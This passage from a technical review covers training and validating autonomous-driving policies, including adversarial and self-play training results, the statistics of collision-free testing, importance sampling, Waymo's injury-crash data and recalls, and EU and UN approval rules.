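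GIGAFLOW varies driving behaviour by giving each copy of the policy different reward weights. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy this way for 100 billion steps and tested it on BehaviorBench. On the interactive set, it averaged 55 among IDM cars, SMART cars and replayed drivers, none of which were in its training, while the simple self-play policy averaged 43. Over all eight kinds of traffic, the varied policy caused collisions in 3.8% of runs, against about 6% for the simple one, but it reached its goal less often (68% against 77%). The comparison does not isolate the effect of varied partners, because the varied policy was also rewarded for comfort and lane position, which the benchmark scores directly.

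Sisask and colleagues in Tartu varied the reward weights, but their policies still did worse than GIGAFLOW on outside benchmarks. They list excessive reliance on other vehicles' cooperation among the likely reasons.

Adding self-play partners to other traffic does not necessarily help either. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained among replayed and IDM cars with versions that also met up to ten copies of themselves, and found no consistent advantage from the copies across six tests. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* found that anchoring self-play to a small amount of human driving improved coordination with simulated stand-ins for people.

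### Training against a driver who causes trouble

Random variety may rarely produce the behaviour that a particular policy handles worst. Adversarial training searches for it. ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), treats training as a game in which the policy tries to raise its expected return and another driver tries to lower it:

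max over policies, min over adversaries: E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The driving policy and an adversarial traffic model are trained in turns. The traffic model proposes 32 paths for one nearby car, and a quick geometric calculation estimates the policy's return for each path from the policy's five latest drives in that scene. The program then chooses a path, favouring those with low returns. If one path would leave the policy with a return of 20 and another with 40, the traffic model also learns to favour the first. A penalty for departing from ordinary traffic keeps the paths physically plausible. Because the traffic model is trained to lower the policy's whole return, it may also make the policy's car stall or leave its lane without a collision.

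The team trained policies on 400 Waymo scenarios in MetaDrive and tested them on 100 others. These are crash rates, averaged over six learning algorithms with five training runs each:

| Traffic in the test | Trained on replayed traffic | Trained with ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | 20.9% | 15.9% |
| ADV-0 adversary | 37.4% | 28.9% |
| CAT adversary | 36.8% | 27.1% |
| SAGE adversary | 33.9% | 26.3% |
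| Heuristic adversary | 31.0% | 21.7% |

The ADV-0 policies had not trained against attacks generated by CAT, SAGE or the heuristic, but crashes under these attacks still fell by 22% to 30%. In tests with one of the six algorithms, policies crashed less when the adversary kept learning, with a crash rate of 25.5% for the full method, compared with 34.4% for replay training and 37.8% for an adversary trained only against the initial policy.

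In the test procedure for generated attacks, however, every attacker is a single car whose path is fixed in advance, based on an earlier drive by the ego vehicle. It does not respond if the ego vehicle drives differently during the test. Success against such attackers does not show how a policy would handle a driver who hesitates, starts to yield and then changes their mind.

A second test used 500 recorded scenes with near-collisions, hard braking or unusual movements. When traffic reacted according to set rules, policies trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of runs, compared with 90% for policies trained on replay. With replayed traffic, the rates were 61% and 85%. The metric counts only near misses that did not end in a collision, so it cannot replace a crash rate. The main comparison for these scenes does not include a crash rate.

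### Going back and trying another style

A policy can also fail by being too polite. On the interactive set, the varied policy of Wei and colleagues ran out of time in 23% of runs, about six times as often as it caused a collision. More practice tends to repeat such failures, because the policy yields again each time. Their method, CounterPlay, therefore returns to an earlier moment and tries a different driving style:

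1. After a failed training run, look back over up to six seconds at the policy's own estimates of its future reward. Find the latest stored moment when the estimate was at least halfway between its peak and its value at failure. With a peak of 0.8 and a final value of 0.2, the threshold is 0.5.
2. Restart from that moment in five styles, from cautious to aggressive. The other cars react to what happens.
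3. Keep a retry only if it reaches the goal and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road that would not have done so otherwise, or does so sooner.
4. Repeat the best retry with new random numbers. If it succeeds again, train the policy to drive that way in its normal style.

About 41% of the searches found a usable retry, and 88% of those passed the repeat. The whole procedure took 1 billion steps, 1% of the original training. It raised the average score from 58.5 to 66.6 on the interactive set and from 66.8 to 75.9 on the random set. These are the interactive scores, with ordinary self-play for the same number of steps as a comparison:

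| Other drivers | Similar drivers in training? | Before | More self-play | CounterPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | No | 49 | 51 | 60 |
| SMART | No | 59 | 57 | 66 |
| Replayed human drivers | No | 56 | 54 | 64 |
| Simple self-play policy | No | 67 | 65 | 74 |
| Aggressive | Yes | 68 | 69 | 76 |
| Normal | Yes | 61 | 62 | 70 |
| Cautious | Yes | 49 | 51 | 57 |
| Mixed | Yes | 59 | 61 | 67 |

The last four rows are a weak test of generalisation, because the policy's original network drives those cars. The first four rows are a more informative test, and the gains there are about as large. Using older versions of the policy as partners for some of the cars, a common way to add variety, left the average almost unchanged at 58.7.

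Most of CounterPlay's improvement comes from finishing more runs. It completed 46% of the runs that had previously timed out, while more self-play completed 5%. At-fault collisions fell from 3.8% to 2.6% of runs, but more self-play reduced them further, to 2.2%. Driving more aggressively can also raise the benchmark score. Just switching the original policy to its aggressive style raised its score to 70, with at-fault collisions in 4.4% of runs. CounterPlay in the same style scored 74, with at-fault collisions in 1.9% of runs, which is better evidence that the policy had learned when to be assertive.

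Wei and colleagues tested only one starting policy, and the search can find only solutions that one of the five hand-chosen styles produces. During training, the method rejects retries that harm other vehicles, but the tests did not measure how the finished policy affected the vehicles around it. A policy that completed more turns because other vehicles braked harder for it would therefore appear better in these results.

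## How much testing would show that a policy is safe?

A policy can get through a test without a collision and still crash far too often. If it crashes with probability p in each episode and the episodes are independent, the chance of n episodes without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The bound is about 3% for 100 episodes and 0.3% for 1,000. A policy with a higher crash rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing without a collision. Several collision-free results from earlier sections leave a lot of room for crashes:

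| Result without a collision | Episodes | 95% bound on the collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that tests whether oncoming drivers will yield | 20 | 14% |
| Main-road and side-road encounters, Sisask and colleagues | 63 | 4.6% |
| Intersections with an uncertainty fallback, Hoel and colleagues | 100 | 3.0% |
| Aachen intersections with both checks, Krasowski and colleagues | About 1,450 | 0.2% (collisions caused by the car) |

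A single collision in 100 episodes raises the upper bound on the true collision rate from 3% to 4.7%. The 9 collisions in 100 episodes reported for BAP-SRL are consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 16%.

The calculation assumes independent episodes. If a policy always responds the same way and the simulator replays the same scene, 100 runs contain no more information than one. Choosing among policies also weakens the result. If a developer tests 20 policies that each crash in 3% of episodes, there is about a 62% chance that at least one completes 100 episodes without a collision.

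### From episodes to miles

Crash statistics for human drivers are usually per mile, so a comparison requires an assumption about how much driving each episode represents. For 1,000 episodes without a collision, the 0.3% bound could mean very different things:

| Assumption | Crash rate that the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| Each episode is 15 seconds of ordinary driving at 20 mph | One per 28 miles |
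| Each episode is a left turn, a car makes one per mile, and it never crashes elsewhere | One per 330 miles |
| Each episode is a difficult scene that occurs once per 100 miles, and the car never crashes elsewhere | One per 33,000 miles |

The best-known comparison with human drivers comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. It gives a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in the United States, or one per 526,000 miles. With an allowance for unreported crashes, the rate is one per 262,000 miles. Even under the most favourable assumption in the table, the test cannot rule out a crash rate 16 times the reported human rate. Under the left-turn assumption, showing that the policy matches that rate would take about 1.6 million turns without a collision.

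Crash rates also depend on what counts as a crash. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* gives an average of 42,017 miles between crashes for self-driving test cars from 2014 to 2017, compared with about 500,000 miles for conventional cars. But 60% of the collisions in the test-car reports were at relative speeds below 10 mph, and human drivers may leave many such collisions unreported.

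### Why deaths take hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock apply the same bound to deaths. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The number of miles without a death needed to show that a car is at least this safe, with 95% confidence, is

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

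A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. A safe car could also easily fail the test, which is to drive that far without a death. The distance was chosen so that a car exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of passing. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

If deaths do occur, the required distance grows:

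| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a human-level rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car is 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the car really is 20% better and gives the test an 80% chance of showing it. If the car's death rate is 5% lower than the human rate, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. The human rate also changes over time, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

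The argument also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, a point Jones (2025) quotes from Lorenzo Strigini in a mailing-list post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A developer who updates the software every few weeks therefore cannot simply add up the miles from all versions.

A fast simulator such as GIGAFLOW, which costs less than $5 per million km, could cover 275 million miles for no more than about $2,200. But this would only measure the crash rate among simulated drivers. Tests with a real car, or with its full software and realistic sensor data, are much slower, so each mile has to provide far more information.

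### Making dangerous encounters more common

Testers can get more information by estimating the probability of danger without waiting for dangerous events to occur at their natural rate. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues for measuring this probability because nobody can completely define "correct" driving. For example, whether a car is right to run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming from behind depends on whom it endangers. The paper estimates how often a measure of safety, such as the shortest time to collision, falls below a threshold in ordinary traffic.

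**Importance sampling** makes dangerous encounters more common in the test and then gives each one less weight in the result. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, write the estimated crash rate as

μ̂ = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where n is the number of test drives and xᵢ is everything the other road users do in drive i. I(xᵢ) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability of that traffic on the road, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test.

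Suppose an oncoming driver speeds up instead of yielding in 1 of 10,000 left turns. The policy crashes in 20% of these encounters and never otherwise, so its true crash rate is 1 in 50,000 turns. A tester makes the encounter 1,000 times more frequent, so that it occurs in 1 of 10 turns:

1. In 10,000 test turns, the car meets about 1,000 drivers who speed up.
2. It crashes about 200 times.
3. Each crash has a weight of p/q = 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001.
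4. The estimated rate is 200 × 0.001 / 10,000 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.

With 200 crashes, the estimate has a standard error of about 7%. Ordinary testing would take 10 million turns to produce as many crashes.

The test in this example changes only one thing, but a test over a longer drive may change many choices by many road users. The weight is then the product of all the ratios. With 100 changed choices and a ratio of 0.9 or 1.1 for each, the weight could be anywhere from 0.00003 to 14,000, so a few drives could dominate the average. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* notes that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most such tests cover only short scenes with few road users.

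### Virtual drivers trained to expose failures

In a 2023 *Nature* study, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues addressed this problem by using reinforcement learning to control the surrounding traffic. The virtual drivers behave normally most of the time, but at critical moments some of them make dangerous manoeuvres more often than real drivers do. Because only a few of the drivers' choices change, the weights stay manageable.

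Such drivers are hard to train for the same reason as safe cars, because dangerous events are rare. The team uses dense reinforcement learning, which removes the uneventful steps and connects the critical ones directly. The 2024 version of *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, by Liu and Feng, explains mathematically why this helps. If the uneventful data contribute nothing to the gradient on average, leaving them out reduces the variance of the gradient estimate without changing its expected value. If one in a million samples is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million. This result assumes that individual gradients are about as large in critical samples as in others, which is most plausible early in training.

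*Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), an announcement from Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, describes tests of a real car on an urban and a highway test track. A computer added virtual traffic to what the car perceived, so a virtual driver could run a red light in front of it without endangering anyone. The announcement reports a 99.99% reduction in test miles, a factor of 10,000, while the researchers themselves give a range from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 100,000.

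The gain was smaller in later work by Feng's group. Yang and colleagues tested three simulated cars in overtaking scenes. They worked out which traffic would be dangerous using **surrogate models**, simple driving programs that stand in for the car under test. Estimating the cars' crash rates in ordinary traffic took 70 million to 157 million tests. Using three surrogates with equal influence reduced this number by a factor of 27 to 36. Adjusting their influence to suit the car under test raised the factor to between 43 and 46.

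### When the weights are wrong

Yang and colleagues also show how the method can fail. They tested one car in traffic designed around a single surrogate that drove more cautiously than the car. The test rarely included situations that were dangerous for the car but not for the surrogate, and the estimate did not converge to the true crash rate. They could detect the error only because they had also run more than 100 million ordinary tests, which someone testing a real car would not have for comparison.

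The weights also require a correct value of p. If drivers in the left-turn example actually speed up in 1 of 2,000 turns, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. More test drives would make the wrong estimate more precise without revealing the error.

Getting p right is hardest for dangerous behaviour, because there are few recordings of it. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates ordinary from risky behaviour within its traffic model to make better use of limited crash data. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) retrieves records of similar real crashes when it generates a new one. Emergency responses occurred in 22% of its generated crashes, up from 12% without the records but still below the 32% in real crashes.

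Events missing from the traffic model are a more serious problem. If the model contains no motorcycles, the test will never produce a motorcycle crash, and reweighting cannot add one. The resulting crash rate covers only the kinds of traffic the designers included, even if its confidence interval is narrow.

### Dangerous scenes that a good driver could survive

Many testing methods look for failures without estimating how often they would occur. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) started from reconstructed crashes in China and varied their details to find scenarios that the driving software Baidu Apollo could not handle. The search covered 84% of the safety-critical scenarios. That figure measures how thorough the search was and does not indicate Apollo's crash rate on the road.

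A failure is most useful to developers if the car could have avoided it. Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, generate scenes that are dangerous but meant to be avoidable. One vehicle becomes the attacker, and the program chooses its movement twice a second:

1. A network trained on recorded traffic rates 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning. The program keeps the 20 most probable.
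2. A second network estimates, for each of these, whether the ego vehicle could still avoid the attacker.
3. Among the movements that leave a way out, the program picks the one that brings the attacker closest. If there are none, it picks the one nearest to being avoidable.

Cui and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 Waymo scenes and 1,000 nuPlan scenes. They first let the ego vehicle repeat its recorded path, to see whether the attacker would hit a car that did not react. Then they gave control to Diffusion Planner, the imitation planner from the nuPlan comparison, to see how many scenes it could solve:

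| Method | Waymo: collisions on recorded path | Waymo: solved by planner | nuPlan: collisions on recorded path | nuPlan: solved by planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% | 87.7% | 31.0% |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% | 74.9% | 61.5% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% | 59.0% | 69.1% |
| SaFeR without step 2 | 82.7% | 52.7% | not tested | not tested |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 80.1% |

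Without the avoidability check, the attacker caused slightly more collisions, but the planner solved far fewer scenes. ADV-BMT was the most aggressive method, and the planner failed in about two-thirds of its scenes. Cui and colleagues conclude that most of its collisions were unavoidable, but a better planner might have prevented some of them.

The planner's success shows that a scene was solvable. However, Cui and colleagues also used Diffusion Planner to collect part of the data for the avoidability network, so the check may favour that planner. The network also accounts only for the distance to the attacker, so an escape that it counts as possible might take the car off the road or into a third vehicle.

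None of these percentages estimates a crash rate in traffic. When Cui and colleagues kept only the 10 most probable movements in step 1 instead of 20, collisions on the recorded path in the Waymo scenes fell from 76% to 20%. The recordings were the same, so the difference came entirely from this test setting. Importance sampling could not correct for its effect, because the program always chooses the most dangerous permitted movement and gives all the others a probability of zero.

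### A driving test in two parts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that independent testers use both approaches. Their Behavioral Competency Test, like a driving-licence exam, puts the car in known situations at different levels of risk. Their Driving Intelligence Test puts it in simulated traffic with added dangerous encounters and uses importance sampling to estimate its crash rate. Neither test requires access to the car's software.

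The competency test includes ordinary situations because a search limited to extreme scenes could miss many failures. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving self-driving cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) covers 14 driving skills, such as responding when another car cuts in, and runs each test case three times. If a vehicle passes all three runs of a case, its failure rate in that case could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence), so evidence of safety has to come from many cases combined.

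Even a perfect score on the cut-in cases would not show how often the car gets into such situations. A car that lingers in other drivers' blind spots will experience more cut-ins, but a test that begins with the cut-in starts too late to detect this habit. The Driving Intelligence Test lets encounters develop from ordinary traffic, so it can detect the habit if its simulated drivers overlook cars in their blind spots about as often as real drivers do.

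## What do driverless fleets and regulators rely on?

Driverless taxi companies and regulators combine many of the methods and tests described so far. The largest public record comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

### What Waymo discloses about its system

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a car that combines cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) with a detailed map. A few large neural networks turn this information into a planned path. Three other parts of the system resemble methods from earlier sections:

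- **Closed-loop simulation.** Simulated road users react to the car. Waymo considers this essential for reinforcement learning and finds replayed recordings insufficient.
- **An onboard validation layer.** A separate system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks paths that break a limit or risk a collision.
- **A critic.** An AI model searches real and simulated driving for bad behaviour, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking, so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases.

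The validation layer does the same job as the safety layers described earlier, but it also uses AI, and Waymo lists reinforcement learning among its techniques. Proofs for layers with fixed formulas therefore do not automatically apply to it.

In its descriptions of these parts, Waymo mentions reinforcement learning only in connection with simulation and the validation layer. It does not specify the reward, how much of the training uses reinforcement learning, or how often the layer rejects a path. Lu and colleagues at Waymo described combining imitation with reinforcement learning in much more detail in 2022, but they tested a research policy in log replay, and their study does not show what the taxis use today.

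Other developers have published more about their training but have no comparable road record. Apple, which developed GIGAFLOW, operates no driverless fleet. *RAD* alternates reinforcement learning with imitation. Some of its co-authors worked at Horizon Robotics, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, but the paper's results come from reconstructed scenes.

### 271 million miles

The safety data that Waymo released in September 2026 compare its cars with human drivers in the same areas. The table gives the number of vehicles per million miles that were in a crash with any reported injury, regardless of fault:

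| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo rate | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected for human drivers. With this many crashes, chance alone could change the reduction by only about three percentage points in either direction. The way Waymo calculates the human rate matters more. For example, Waymo's crash rates in Los Angeles and Atlanta are almost the same, but the reduction is 65% in one city and 87% in the other because the human benchmarks differ so much.

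The reduction also varies by type of crash. In collisions between vehicles at intersections, the category that covers a failed left turn, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 404. In front-to-rear collisions, it had 88 where the benchmark predicts 169. Those 88 make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but the published totals do not show how often the Waymo car was in front.

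Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo's count could rise, because it leaves a case out of this category until it has the police report. Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo had no such crashes in Atlanta, but the benchmark predicts only about two over the distance driven there, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none.

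### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The method comes from papers by Waymo researchers and their colleagues in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, one of which covers the first 56.7 million miles. It has four steps:

1. Take police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. Divide the number of crashed vehicles by the number of miles driven. Counting crashes instead would make human drivers look too safe, because a crash involves an average of 1.8 vehicles while a fleet's record usually counts only its own.
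3. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since crash rates are usually higher in dense areas.
4. Increase the injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police.

Without the last step, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be about 74%. The data on airbags support the larger reduction. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened, and that comparison is not adjusted for unreported crashes.

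Counting airbag deployments also helps answer the objection that Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty and so have fewer people to injure, because an airbag can open whether or not the car has passengers.

Waymo's cars are newer than the average car, but this explains little of why they have fewer injury claims than human drivers. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent models.

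The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it does not show how Waymo compares with attentive, sober drivers. It also does not adjust for time of day. The data contain almost no driving in snow and exclude freeways.

Independent research on road testing in general also applies here. Strigini's warning about changing systems is relevant because Waymo combines miles from many versions of its software. Kalra and Paddock's calculation shows why deaths are harder to assess than injuries, and Waymo itself considers its mileage too low to compare fatal crashes separately.

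### Why reinforcement learning cannot take the credit

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its service as a whole causes fewer injuries per mile than average human driving on the surface streets where it operates. The service includes the sensors, the maps, the validation layer, the choice of where to drive, and remote staff who give the car information in confusing situations. Some of the benefit doesn't depend on learning, because a computer can't be drunk or distracted by a phone.

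To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, Waymo would have to compare cars that drive on similar roads with the same equipment and safety checks but differently trained policies. Lu and colleagues made this kind of comparison in simulation and found that adding reinforcement learning to imitation learning reduced failures. The road data include no such comparison, so they cannot show whether the effect is larger or smaller in traffic.

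### Failures that a low crash rate can hide

Recalls filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), document some of the unusual scenes that Waymo's software handled badly. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo recalled the software in February 2024 because it had wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move. Cars with the same software can repeat the same mistake, whereas two human drivers might have reacted differently.

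In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars because they could drive past a school bus that had stopped for children. The Austin school district had reported at least 19 such cases since the start of the school year, at least five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not add to the injury rate, so a fleet can have a good crash record and still repeatedly drive dangerously. Neither recall was attributed to a particular training method.

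### How the EU combines different kinds of evidence

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs approval before it can sell a fully automated vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the requirements for the automated driving system, which it defines as the hardware and software that together drive the car. The approval therefore covers the whole system, regardless of how the manufacturer trained it.

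The evidence comes from several sources, each with its own weakness:

| Evidence | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario list | Turns, lane changes, cut-ins, pedestrians, equipment failures and other foreseeable dangers | Nobody can list every danger |
| Review of the safety concept | The manufacturer's analysis of risks and its procedures for managing them | Much of the information comes from the manufacturer |
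| Track tests | Lane keeping, lane changes and collision avoidance, often with dummy road users | Few runs in staged scenes |
| Road tests | Junctions, roundabouts, local traffic rules and roadworks | Testers cannot safely stage the worst encounters |
| Simulation | Many more variations, if the manufacturer shows that its tools are credible | Results depend on the simulated traffic and sensors |
| Reporting after approval | Safety in actual use | Some problems appear only once the public is exposed to them |

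The authority cannot base approval on simulation alone. It has to conduct or witness physical tests, for which it chooses combinations of speeds, road users and other conditions. The tests must also show that the car does not disrupt traffic, for example by stopping too often.

For a left turn across oncoming traffic, the regulation specifies that drivers with priority should not have to slow down. In dense traffic it allows smaller gaps, calculated from a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking of at most 3 m/s². Under these assumptions, a driver approaching at 15 m/s would need 60 metres to stop, compared with about 40 metres under the RSS values used earlier, so the European rule requires less of the oncoming driver.

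Some requirements allow for unavoidable collisions. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in full view at no more than 5 km/h. If an obstacle hides the pedestrian, the car only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before the impact.

The regulation also suggests an overall target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one per 250 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the target would take about 30 million hours without a death. A short series of physical tests can reveal that a car fails to yield, but it cannot measure a death rate this low, which is why the review and later reporting are so important.

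The EU still limits most such vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift this limit first for automated valet parking, where the car parks itself at up to 30 km/h.

### New UN rules and the safety case

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a UN vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must have their safety management audited, show that their simulations are credible, and monitor their vehicles in use.

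They must also submit a **safety case**, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. One claim might be that the car yields correctly when turning left anywhere in its service area. The evidence could include simulated turns with different gaps, track tests with a dummy vehicle and data from supervised driving. A reviewer can ask whether the simulated drivers behave realistically, or whether the tests include a motorcycle hidden behind a van.

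According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and later monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Assessors still run tests to check the manufacturer's claims. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal that would let assessors base these tests on the safety case and include conditions the system isn't designed for. This would make it harder to train a policy specifically to pass the tests, but the result would depend more on the assessor's skill.

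The rules exist in two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the June vote.

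The parallel Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers countries with other systems, including the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country decides through its own procedures how much of such a regulation to adopt. NHTSA is separately updating its voluntary guidance and plans to accept comments until July 2027.

Work on the UN rules continues, and GlobalAutoRegs lists an October 2026 proposal by Japan to examine end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Japan is concerned that investigators may be unable to see why such a system acted as it did, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. This could weaken a safety case, because a manufacturer that cannot explain a failure will also struggle to show that an update has fixed it.

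Another October document, from the European Commission, examines whether near misses could warn of danger before crashes occur. In a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the Commission measured how well two simple signals separated crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, time to collision scored 0.83 and distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.88. Such signals could reveal a problem sooner than injury statistics, but at these scores they would also miss some dangers and raise false alarms.
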